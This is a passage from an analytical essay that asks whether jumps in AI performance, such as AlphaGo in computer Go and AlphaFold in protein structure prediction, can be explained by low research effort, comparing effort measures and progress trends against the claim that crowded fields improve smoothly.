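Neglect could also be measured by comparing effort with the value at stake. A task worth $10 billion a year looks neglected if it attracts only $1 million of research, while an unprofitable hobby with the same budget does not. By this standard computer Go might not have been neglected, since a strong Go program had little commercial value. The standard also creates a difficulty for the AI forecast, because it implies that AI was a neglected field in 2021, and perhaps for years afterwards. Christiano's 2021 estimate of $10 billion a year for AI research was roughly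 a hundredth of one per cent of world output, which was very little for a technology that he thought might transform the whole economy.

Comparing a task with similar fields avoids having to estimate its value. However, ranking fifty AI tasks by effort and calling the bottom ten neglected would label a fifth of them neglected even if all fifty received billions. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. Learning Atari from little play looks neglected beside language modelling but might look crowded beside games that hardly anyone studies.

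The reasons for expecting smoothness help to choose among these baselines. Averaging depends on how many separate improvements a field makes, so it calls for an absolute count. An effort surge depends on how much one newcomer could add, which suggests comparing the field's present budget with what the richest plausible entrant could spend on it. Value also matters, because it affects whether the entrant will bother. Researchers can make both measurements before any jump. A field that spends $1 million a year when several large companies could easily spend $100 million on it is exposed to a surge, even if none ever comes.

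The remaining baseline, effort after the jump, is unreliable because success attracts money and people. If a field had five researchers before a breakthrough and 500 afterwards, the breakthrough may have attracted the other 495, so the contrast doesn't show that the field was neglected before. Suppose that 1,000 fields each spend $2 million a year, and that ten of them jump by luck. Investors then raise the budgets of those ten to $50 million, while the other 990 stay at $2 million. If we call a field neglected when it used to spend less than a tenth of what it spends five years later, all ten fields that jumped were neglected and none of the others were. Neglect and jumps are perfectly correlated, although effort had nothing to do with any of the jumps.

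Using the spending that followed a jump as the baseline for neglect isn't completely circular, since a field could jump and still attract no money. But this baseline mostly measures whether people found the jump interesting. The successful team's own spending before its result could have helped cause the jump, so an honest account would separate it from the spending that came afterward.

Even spending before the result can mislead, because effort may have gone to work that already looked promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed effort in computer chess for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, but found nothing convincing.

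### General-purpose models

All these measures are harder to apply when one model can do thousands of tasks. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including about $500 million on final training runs. Suppose a model from such a programme suddenly became the best at reading medieval handwriting, a task that nobody at the company had thought about but on which specialists had been spending $6 million a year. Whether the task was neglected would depend on how much of the company's general spending counts as spending on it.

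If the whole $5 billion counts, the task was extremely crowded, and the jump is evidence against the rate claim. One argument for counting it all is that knowledge isn't used up. Training on photographs, Latin and modern handwriting may all have helped the model read charters, and using it for that doesn't make it less useful for writing software. But this rule assigns the same $5 billion to every task the model can do. Effort then hardly differs between tasks, so nobody can test whether jumps become rarer as effort rises.

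If none of the $5 billion counts, tasks can still be compared, but jumps by general models become easy to attribute to neglect. The task counts as neglected under any measure that left the specialists below the threshold, because nobody at the company was aiming at it. An AI company could spend a trillion dollars on a model that suddenly acquired a dozen unexpected abilities, and each would count as a jump in a neglected field.

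A compromise would be to split the cost according to some measure of relevance, as Bloom and colleagues did for companies with several businesses. If a hundred-thousandth of the model's training data concerned old manuscripts, the task's share would be $50,000 of the $5 billion, or $5,000 if only the final run counts. Either amount is so small beside the specialists' budget that splitting by training data comes close to counting none of the cost. Bloom and colleagues could also use patents as a public record of what each company was working on, whereas AI companies seldom publish the make-up of their training data. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

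Help from outside a field was a minor worry for Bloom and colleagues. If discoveries elsewhere were improving computer chips, research productivity should have gone up, but they found that it had gone down. Outside help is a bigger problem for the neglect explanation, because it can cause a jump that the field's own effort does not explain. It is probably least misleading to measure effort aimed at the task separately from general research that might improve performance on it, and to report both whenever a general model's performance jumps.

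Whichever account a defender uses, performance and effort have to be measured at the same level, either for a single task or across many. Spending on general models is a reason to expect smooth progress in an average over many tasks, but a much weaker reason to expect it on each task. A defender can't count the $5 billion when arguing that AI is too crowded a field for jumps, then leave it out when a particular ability jumps. He can consistently forecast that the average will rise smoothly while single abilities jump, but that forecast is less reassuring if one of those abilities is the step to very powerful AI.

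## Was computer Go neglected before AlphaGo?

Weaker Go players hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and stronger ones hold dan ranks, which count up. Professionals have separate dan ranks. When two amateurs play, the weaker one usually starts with about one extra stone on the board for each rank between them, so players call a one-rank difference in strength "a stone". In 2021 Christiano used stones to argue that AlphaGo was a smaller jump than people thought, but within a few hours he doubled his estimate of the jump.

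### How far ahead of the trend?

Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that Go programs were improving by about one stone a year. Christiano applied this rate to the whole period from 1980 to 2015 and put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was 4 to 5 stones stronger than those programs by DeepMind's ratings. Christiano therefore counted four or five years of progress in about four years, and attributed one of the stones to extra hardware. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than this AlphaGo.

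DeepMind's strongest program was about eight stones better again. Christiano estimated that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, about three of them due to computing power, and granted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competitor. Later in the conversation he redid the sum in Elo points. He took the old rate as 200 Elo a year and put the strongest program 3,200 Elo above the 2012 system, five years on:

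3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. That left seven to nine years, which he later revised to a best guess of ten.

Christiano called this program AlphaZero, but the ratings are for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. His baseline also seems to be three years too early. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) compared AlphaGo with the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, a commercial program that had reached 6 dan. Starting from 2015 raises the unadjusted figure from 11 years to about 14.

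Those 14 years came in more than one step. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four versions of the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The table converts each gain into years at the old rate of 200 Elo a year, then subtracts the time since the previous version.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
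| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 5 to 6 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 0.9 |

No single version of AlphaGo reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. Go qualifies only if we count two years of work at DeepMind as one event.

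The old trend was also less regular than a steady stone a year. At the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, the winning program played strong teenagers with a handicap. In one year, the handicap it needed fell from 17 stones to 13, and in another three years it did not fall at all. Progress had slowed just before AlphaGo. If the best programs went from 4 or 5 dan in 2012 to 6 dan in 2015, they gained between a third and two thirds of a stone a year. At that rate, the first AlphaGo's lead of about five stones would be 8 to 16 years of progress instead of six.

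Forecasts before the match varied just as widely. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. But Brundage noted in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match, that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years.

### Stones or Elo?

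Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess would look like if somebody measured it in pawn handicaps, and he worried that people had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable after the fact. He thought that Elo was the obvious choice and that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap.

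The choice matters a great deal if stones mean real handicaps. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, which puts Lee Sedol three stones above Crazy Stone, or three years of progress at the old rate. But Brundage put Lee's level at around 3,500 Elo, which is nearly 1,600 above Crazy Stone, or eight years of progress.

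Handicap stones seem to be worth more Elo to stronger players. In DeepMind's tests, a four-stone handicap raised the rating of Pachi, an open-source program, by 458 points, and those of the stronger programs Zen and Crazy Stone by 525 and 597. The effect may be much larger near the top. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* reports that FineArt, a later program, wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals after giving them two stones, which implies a lead of about 380 Elo even with the handicap. According to *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above the best human's. If FineArt is about that far ahead of the professionals it plays, two stones are worth over 1,000 points at that level.

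Christiano replied that he was not counting handicaps. By "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference, the one that equals a stone among ordinary amateurs, and DeepMind put this at about 230 points. He added that the graph of the old trend dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. (Grace's report is from December 2013.)

This answers the charge of hindsight, and it means his count of stones is just Elo divided by 230. The old trend is still somewhat uncertain because Grace's records are mostly in ranks, many of them from years when programs were weak. If a rank corresponded to less Elo at that level, programs were improving by less than 200 Elo a year, and Christiano's method makes the jump look too small. The exaggeration from self-play makes it look too large.

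### Who was working on Go?

Grace's report, written more than two years before the Lee Sedol match, also described the effort going into Go. She named fourteen programs. Individuals or pairs had developed nine, including Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs, and university groups had developed the other five. DeepMind started its project in about 2014, and its first paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors. Brundage put the team at 15 to 20 people, more than had worked on any earlier Go program he knew of.

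computer-go.info gives a busier picture of the old field. It reports that growing numbers of programmers had been working full time on Go since about 1990, increasingly in teams. So Go was not just a hobby, even if most teams were tiny. The newcomers were not all outsiders either. David Silver and Aja Huang, the first two authors of the AlphaGo paper, had both published research on computer Go before 2011.

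The growth in headcount is too small to explain the jump by itself. If the university groups averaged four people each, about 30 to 40 people worked on Grace's fourteen programs, and DeepMind's 20 would have increased the total by half to two thirds. With the diminishing returns that Erdil and colleagues found in Stockfish, two years at that larger size would produce a jump of about five months' worth of progress. The largest team grew fivefold, from four people to 20, but even that would produce a jump of less than two years. Returns may have been higher in Go, but they would have to be several times higher to explain a jump of ten years.

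Budgets are harder to compare. At the $150,000 wage used in the previous section, 20 people cost $3 million a year, probably far more than any earlier Go team had. According to computer-go.info, companies began spending seriously on Go in early 2016, and probably somewhat earlier in private.

The gap in hardware was wider. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and Zen on 8, and neither used graphics chips (GPUs), which are much faster at running neural networks. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Training took surprisingly little hardware. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the networks one after another on 50 GPUs for about four weeks in total, or some 35,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $70,000 at $2 an hour. A university group might have raised that much, but not enough to cover all the earlier experiments as well.

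### Computing power or new methods?

Earlier programs chose moves mainly by playing out thousands of random games from the current position. AlphaGo added two neural networks, a policy network to identify promising moves and a value network to estimate who was winning.

DeepMind measured each part's contribution by removing it. On a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, the full program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 1,457 without either network, well below Crazy Stone. So DeepMind's engineers had not built a better conventional program. They may not have tried very hard to, since they used simpler random games than the best rivals did. The 1,433-point gap between the full program and the version without networks therefore probably overstates what the networks added to the best existing methods.

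Running AlphaGo on many machines instead of one added only 250 Elo, about one stone. But the networks needed some specialised hardware to be useful at all. Brundage pointed out that with one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo rated about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. (That test allowed AlphaGo two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone had earned its rating with five, so the comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo.)

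Grace reported that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo, with diminishing gains. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 processors to AlphaGo's 1,202 is a little over five doublings, so the extra processors would have added about 520 Elo to the older program even without diminishing returns. That is less than half of AlphaGo's lead, and the old programs could not have used AlphaGo's GPUs in the same way.

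Methods mattered even more in the later versions. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, was 1,446 Elo stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, even though it ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips instead of 48. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that two changes to the design of the networks each added about 600 Elo.

However, AlphaGo Zero needed much more computing power for training. It played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed more than 70 years to play them. A lone programmer with the same idea could not have trained a program on that scale. New methods explain most of the gain on a given machine, but without DeepMind's budget they would have produced a much weaker program.

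### The comparison with chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) calls chess the most widely studied domain in the history of AI. If more effort makes progress smoother, computer chess should have progressed more smoothly than computer Go.

Computer chess had no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, at least on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The one notable jump was worth about four years of progress. It came in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

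This is more impressive than it sounds, because a ten-year jump takes less Elo in chess than in Go. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007, a quarter of the rate in Go. A single improvement of a little over 500 points would have been a ten-year jump in chess, and a gain as large as the first AlphaGo's, over 1,200 points, would have been a 24-year jump.

But the list covers only programs that the association can test on standard hardware. It leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on IBM's own supercomputer, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. These are two of the best examples of a rich company taking up computer chess, so omitting them may make progress in the field look smoother than it was.

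AlphaZero partly fills this gap, because DeepMind applied one method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. That score of 64 per cent is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo, or two years of progress in chess. AlphaZero's lead in shogi was larger, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. In Go, AlphaZero was slightly stronger than a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days (Silver 2018). That version had won all 100 games against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaZero was well over 1,800 Elo above Crazy Stone.

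This is a rough natural experiment. DeepMind applied similar methods to chess and to Go, which had received less work, and gained at least 18 times as much Elo in Go. Shogi fits the pattern only if it had also received less work than chess, which nobody seems to have measured. Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for simpler, more general code in chess rather than maximum strength, so its gain of 100 Elo may understate what it could have achieved there.

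Draws also limit how large a lead in chess can look. When the best programs rarely lose, most games are still drawn even after a big improvement. Adrien (2024) reports that Stockfish and Lc0, a neural-network program, were only 4 Elo apart on the Swedish list despite their very different designs. But draws don't explain the smooth progress of the 1980s, when the best programs still lost plenty of games.

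Older methods worked much better in chess than in Go, which is a harder problem for the comparison. A chess program can search many moves ahead and judge the resulting positions with rules written by a programmer. In Go, according to *Learning to Play*, "no scientist was able to find successful heuristics" for judging a position. Faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. A larger field might also have been stuck until neural networks provided a good way to judge positions, and its programs might then have made just as large a jump.

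This is another example of Kosoy's reverse causation. Chess programs could be improved in small steps, so many people could usefully work on them. The same work improved Go programs less until someone found a better method, which may be partly why so few people tried.

The contrast in effort between chess and Go is also less clear than it looks. Robert Houdart told an interviewer that he had developed Houdini, the top-rated chess program when Grace wrote her report, entirely by himself. By the size of its leading team, chess was then as neglected as Go. But Houdart credited two open-source programs with many of his ideas, so the size of his team understates the work behind Houdini. The greater effort in chess was mainly the work that people had accumulated and shared over decades.

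### What would a busier field have done?

The low effort put into computer Go before 2014 is well documented, at least in terms of team size and hardware. Grace's record predates AlphaGo, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. The claim that neglect explains this case also requires that low effort made the jump so large, and whether it did depends on what a more active field would have done with neural networks.

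A busier field could probably have started using large neural networks earlier. Researchers had tried neural networks on small Go boards since the 1990s, with weak results. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote a 2008 paper on using them to imitate expert moves, and later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Large neural networks were winning image-recognition contests by 2012, but Go programmers became interested in them in late 2014, according to computer-go.info. DeepMind trained on human games from a public Go server.

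Once programmers adopted neural networks, even small teams improved quickly. Brundage reports that one or two people at Facebook raised their program by 2 to 3 dan in a few months, to a solid 5 dan. A new version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. These gains suggest that the field had a stock of untried ideas, though neither program came close to AlphaGo.

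If a crowded field had started in 2012 and still reached AlphaGo Zero's level in October 2017, it would have gained more than 3,200 Elo in about five years, or roughly 650 a year. That is over three times the old rate, but the gains could have come in many small steps from several teams. On this estimate, neglect explains why the gains were so concentrated, but progress would have been very fast even without neglect.

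The four versions also show some sign of the slowdown expected when a backlog runs out. DeepMind's programs improved by about 1,400 Elo a year up to the Lee Sedol match, about 1,300 a year from then until AlphaGo Master, and about 440 a year after that. But the slowdown may also have happened because DeepMind moved people to other work, or because the programs were approaching the limit of how well anyone can play.

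Some experts may also have seen the jump coming. According to Brundage, experts at a game AI gathering about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go. This is close to the case claim, but they gave no date, size or probability, and Brundage reported it only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Still, together with Grace's record of effort, it makes the case claim plausible as a partial explanation of the jump.

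The rate claim gets much less support. People brought Go into the debate because it had jumped, so it is weak evidence of how often neglected fields jump. Chess is better evidence, because the rate claim predicts smooth progress there. In the invented figures from earlier, a crowded field has a 1 per cent chance of a jump per decade on the rate claim and a 10 per cent chance on the rival view. If the Swedish list had included every important program, its 34 years without a ten-year jump would favour the rate claim by only about 1.4 to one.

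## Was protein structure prediction neglected before AlphaFold?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take years, so for about half a century researchers have tried to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely succeeded in 2020. Yudkowsky put AlphaFold 2 on his list of sudden breakthroughs. Its success is harder to explain by neglect than AlphaGo's, because hundreds of people were already working on the problem.

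CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years, has recorded their progress since John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not yet made public. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are scoring. The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, have no recognisable relative among the proteins of known shape.

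The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the version that CASP uses as the average of four percentages: the shares of a protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a small atom. A random guess typically scores between 20 and 30, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, and a score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Moult considers about 90 competitive with experiment, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

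### How far ahead of the trend?

The best score on the hardest targets was about 35 in 2006, according to a biochemistry paper, *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts it at around 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, and 87 in 2020 for AlphaFold 2. The field therefore gained about half a point a year in the decade before AlphaFold.

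The last few years of that decade were much better than the rest. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who entered the 2018 contest, compared AlphaFold with the trend from 2012 to 2016. He found that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one. Contests are two years apart, so that is about 3.6 years of progress in two, or a jump of about 1.6 years.

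The table applies AI Impacts' formula to these scores, using 60 for the first AlphaFold. The best team of 2012 is very unlikely to have scored below 20, because random guesses score about that, so the best score rose by at most about 5 points a year from 2012 to 2016.

| Years used as the trend | Points a year | AlphaFold (2018): jump in years | AlphaFold 2 (2020): jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
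| 2006 to 2016 | 0.5 | 38 | 52 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 5 at most | 1.6 | 3.4 or more |
| 2006 to 2018 | 2.1 | | 11 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 | | 0.7 |

The first AlphaFold reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on one trend and misses it on the other. AlphaFold 2 reaches it on two trends and misses it on the shortest, while a fourth trend gives only a lower limit on the jump. The long trend is nearly flat, so its results are very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the 2006 score had been 37 instead of 35, AlphaFold 2's jump would be 88 years instead of 52. The short trends are based on only one or two contests each, and AlQuraishi told readers to take his trend with "a mountainful of salt".

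AlphaFold 2 can also be compared with what people expected at the time. In 2018 AlQuraishi extended the trend, including AlphaFold, and found that the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in 2022, though he warned that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue. By that projection, AlphaFold 2's median of 87 on those targets came two years early. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) he recalled that he had not expected most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median over all targets was 92.4, which would make it about eight years early, but he had not written that forecast down beforehand.

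Easy targets do not explain the jump, because the organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few contests. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets.

### Who was working on it?

Many research groups were working on protein structure prediction before AlphaFold. In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries entered 185 methods in CASP. Some of them worked on side problems such as estimating a prediction's accuracy, but AlQuraishi thought that dozens of academic groups, with a few hundred researchers at most, were working on structure prediction itself. Several of those groups had been doing so for decades.

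DeepMind's team was small compared with the rest of the field. AlQuraishi put it at about ten researchers in 2018, although *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, which describes that year's system, lists 19 authors. DeepMind's abstract for AlphaFold 2 lists 30. If 200 people were already in the field, another 30 raised the headcount by 15 per cent. Even if progress were proportional to headcount, two years at that size would put the field less than four months ahead of trend. The lowest estimate of AlphaFold 2's lead over the pre-AlphaFold trends is 3.4 years, which would require the field to have advanced 2.7 times as fast as usual over those two years.

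Spending gives a similar answer if we count only what went to prediction. At $150,000 a head, 200 researchers cost $30 million a year and DeepMind's 30 authors cost $4.5 million. Both figures are rough, and DeepMind surely paid more than a university. AlQuraishi wrote that drug companies had spent virtually nothing on prediction methods, though Jiye Shi of the drug company UCB Pharma co-wrote *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* (de Oliveira, Shi and Deane, 2016).

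The total is far larger if it includes the experiments that produced the data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures from a public database. At an assumed $50,000 each, those structures represent $8.5 billion of laboratory work, most of it by people who were not working on prediction. Publicly funded programmes such as the Structural Genomics Initiative produced some of them, and AlQuraishi credited that programme with partly setting the stage for DeepMind. The spending figure therefore depends far more on whether the field includes this experimental work than on researchers' salaries.

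It is less clear whether the field lacked compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 16 of Google's TPUv3 processors, which it considered roughly equal to 100 to 200 GPUs. Three weeks of that is 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 to $200,000 at $2 an hour. If final training runs made up the same share of research compute as in Denain and Wu's three companies, the whole project would have used roughly $0.4 million to $2 million of compute. DeepMind called the final run relatively modest. AlQuraishi called it a lot by academic standards, but he had also said that academic groups' computers were "not insignificant" when added together. So the field had a fair amount of compute in total, but perhaps no single group had enough.

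Protein structure prediction looks neglected when measured by engineering rather than headcount. According to AlQuraishi, academic laboratories had almost no well-paid research engineers with a software background, and he thought much of the first AlphaFold's success came from the ability to train large models. DeepMind employed professionals who stayed in the same job for years, while universities rely on students and postdocs who leave once they have learned the work. AlphaFold 2's abstract names 18 joint first authors, which would make little sense at a university, where researchers have to build individual reputations.

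The field might still count as crowded under a threshold based only on the size of the largest team. AlQuraishi remarked on the large size of David Baker's and Yang Zhang's laboratories, two of the leading academic groups. To call the field neglected, a defender of the neglect explanation has to count only teams of professional engineers with one shared goal. That is a reasonable measure, but a defender who chose it after DeepMind won would be fitting the definition of neglect to the result.

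### AlQuraishi's complaint

AlQuraishi called the 2018 result an indictment of academic science. He contrasted protein folding, a central problem of biochemistry, with Go, which only a handful of researchers had worked on and which had no applications beyond the game. Then he asked, "How can a problem of such vital importance be so badly neglected?" He had just described dozens of groups with decades of experience, so by "neglected" he meant that the field wasted much of its effort.

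AlQuraishi's main evidence was that research groups kept secrets. Because CASP announced results every two years, groups tended to hide their discoveries until the next announcement and to rediscover each other's work. In 2018 Jinbo Xu's group predicted the distances between amino acids well but had a crude way of turning them into a shape, while Zhang's group had cruder predictions but a sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought that combining Xu's predictions with Zhang's program might have rivalled the first AlphaFold.

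If AlQuraishi was right, a combination went untried in a crowded field because researchers weren't talking to one another. This is a problem for the rate claim, because one of Christiano's reasons for expecting smooth progress is that somebody in a crowded field soon tries each promising idea, which assumes people hear about the ideas. AlQuraishi thought machine learning was healthier because researchers there usually shared results within months. A hundred AI companies that kept their methods secret might leave more combinations untried than ten that published everything.

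He was harsher about the drug companies, which he said had let an outsider beat them at a problem far more important to them than to Google's parent company. He compared this to a drug company winning an image-recognition contest while the technology companies hardly noticed. But in his 2020 essay he doubted that structure prediction would do much for drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes at later stages, and said he had wanted the companies to support it as basic research. On that view, the companies were shortsighted but weren't ignoring easy profits, so a test of neglect based on commercial value could find that the problem was neglected or that it wasn't.

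AlQuraishi readily admitted that he had his own reasons to be upset. His method had done badly in the contest, and he wondered whether academics like him still had a future in the field. Xu posted comments below the essay, and AlQuraishi recommended them to his readers.

He also published his complaint just after the 2018 contest, too late for it to count as a prediction. Some earlier optimism about the field had nothing to do with resources. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* (2015) reported "a lot of hope for rapid progress" because of a new statistical technique.

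AlQuraishi did, however, make a forecast in the 2018 essay that bears on neglect. He suspected that people were leaving the contest too optimistic, because DeepMind could enter the field only once and the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur. We would expect such a slowdown if a newcomer had used up a backlog of easy improvements. He gave no probability, and added "we'll see".

Progress sped up instead. The first AlphaFold improved the best score by just under 20 points, and AlphaFold 2 improved it by at least 27 more in the same amount of time. That counts against the idea that DeepMind had simply collected gains that the academics had left lying around. It fits better with an effort surge that had not yet ended. The number of authors rose from 19 to 30, about 60 per cent, while the gain rose by a third or more. (Author lists are a crude guide to effort, and two gains are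 not much of a trend.)

### Data, coevolution or attention?

Several things besides DeepMind's effort were changing at the same time, including the supply of data. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to suit it. The coevolution method compares the sequences of related proteins to find pairs that change together, which are therefore probably close in the folded shape. The method improves as more sequences become available, and by 2020 a public database held 180 million. AlQuraishi noticed that even coevolution programs unchanged since 2016 were doing better in 2018.

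More data can help explain why progress came when it did, but it does much less to explain why DeepMind won by so much, because everyone could download the same sequences and structures. CASP is a better experiment here than the history of Go, because in each contest dozens of groups worked on the same targets at the same time, with roughly the same public data and published ideas, and DeepMind still finished well ahead.

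The coevolution method had already produced a large advance without DeepMind. For many years, only about 20 per cent of the best programs' most confident contact predictions were correct. That rose to 47 per cent in 2016, largely because of better statistics, and to 70 per cent in 2018, when several groups began using deep learning effectively. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the 2016 gain one of the biggest on any measure in CASP's history. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, by an academic team that entered in 2018, credits the breakthrough to coevolution and deep learning.

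AlQuraishi thought that the overall gain in accuracy between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's in 2018, although it made few headlines. If he was right, academic groups achieved that gain without any comparable surge in engineering. That would show that new ideas were enough to move this field quickly, though a defender of the neglect explanation could call the gain the start of the same catch-up. Academic groups had also passed the first AlphaFold's 2018 performance by 2020, and even the automatic servers, which must return predictions within 72 hours, were about as good as the best teams of 2018.

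AlphaFold 2 was different because DeepMind had rebuilt the system. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to a table of which amino acids changed together. According to AlQuraishi, writing before DeepMind had published the details, AlphaFold 2 kept the full sequences and used attention, the main mechanism in the transformer networks behind modern language models, to select which ones to use. It then used its first predicted shape to select again, and repeated this many times. DeepMind also trained the whole system end to end, using errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier stage.

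The attention mechanism came from machine learning research outside biology, and the first team to apply it well to protein structure prediction made a large gain. If AlphaFold 2 depended mainly on attention, then even intense effort in the field could not have produced the same advance ten years earlier, and low effort did not cause the delay. But other groups had access to attention too, so its arrival doesn't by itself explain why only one of them got so far.

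AlQuraishi and another group had each built systems that trained end to end before DeepMind did, but these performed poorly. He thought this was because they used less information about related proteins. He had also spent two years on networks that adjust atoms directly in three dimensions, as he believed AlphaFold 2 did, but the computing they needed had slowed him down. So academics had thought of at least two of AlphaFold 2's main ingredients. They seem to have lacked a team with the computing power and engineers to make all the ingredients work together.

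### Which versions survive?

If neglect means too few people or too few years of work, there is strong evidence against the claim that protein structure prediction was neglected. DeepMind's arrival hardly changed the number of researchers, and the field was far from new. It is plausible, though, that the field had neglected engineering before the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of that system's improvement came from simple ideas and half from the sophisticated engineering of its neural network. He doubted that the team would have found the ideas without being able to test so many alternatives.

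The same version explains AlphaFold 2 less well. Work on AlphaFold began about four years before the 2020 contest, so by the time of the larger of the two gains, the field already had the concentrated engineering it had supposedly lacked. A defender can answer that one strong team doesn't make a field crowded, and that with five such teams the improvements would have come out one at a time. That may well be true, but then a field can count as neglected even when the world's best-known AI laboratory has been working in it for years.

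How this case bears on the rate claim depends on how neglect is measured. By headcount, it looks like a jump in a crowded field, at least on the longer trends. Under the invented probabilities from the first section, a jump in a randomly chosen crowded field would favour the rival view by ten to one. But as with Go, people discuss this field because it jumped, so the real evidence is much weaker.

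By the engineering measure, the field was neglected, and the jump is what we would expect if the rate claim were true. But nearly every academic field lacks professional engineers, and most don't have jumps in performance. In the 2020 contest, thirty-nine groups tried to predict how several proteins fit together, a task that AlphaFold 2 did not attempt, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a small improvement since 2018. A shortage of engineers may have made a jump possible both in this task and in the one AlphaFold 2 attempted, but nobody could have predicted from the shortage which task was about to have one.

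The AI forecast holds up better, because the leading AI companies have plenty of the engineering that academic biologists lacked. AlphaFold is a reason to doubt the simpler argument that AI must progress smoothly because so many clever people work on it. Protein structure prediction had hundreds of clever people, a public scoreboard and decades of practice, but the field had not found the design that one team of about 30 developed between two consecutive contests.

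## Can any jump be relabelled as neglect afterwards?

Protein structure prediction looks crowded if you count researchers but neglected if you count engineers. A defender of the neglect explanation who can choose the measure after seeing the result may be able to find neglect behind any jump. Kosoy made this charge against Christiano about the choice of field boundary.

### Technology X

Kosoy imagined a small group that reaches transformative AI by a new method she called Technology X. This looks like a refutation of the AI forecast, since AI as a whole was crowded. But a defender of the neglect explanation could say that hardly anyone had been working on Technology X, so the jump came from a neglected field. Nearly every new method starts with few people working on it, so the same excuse would apply to almost any jump that a new method causes.

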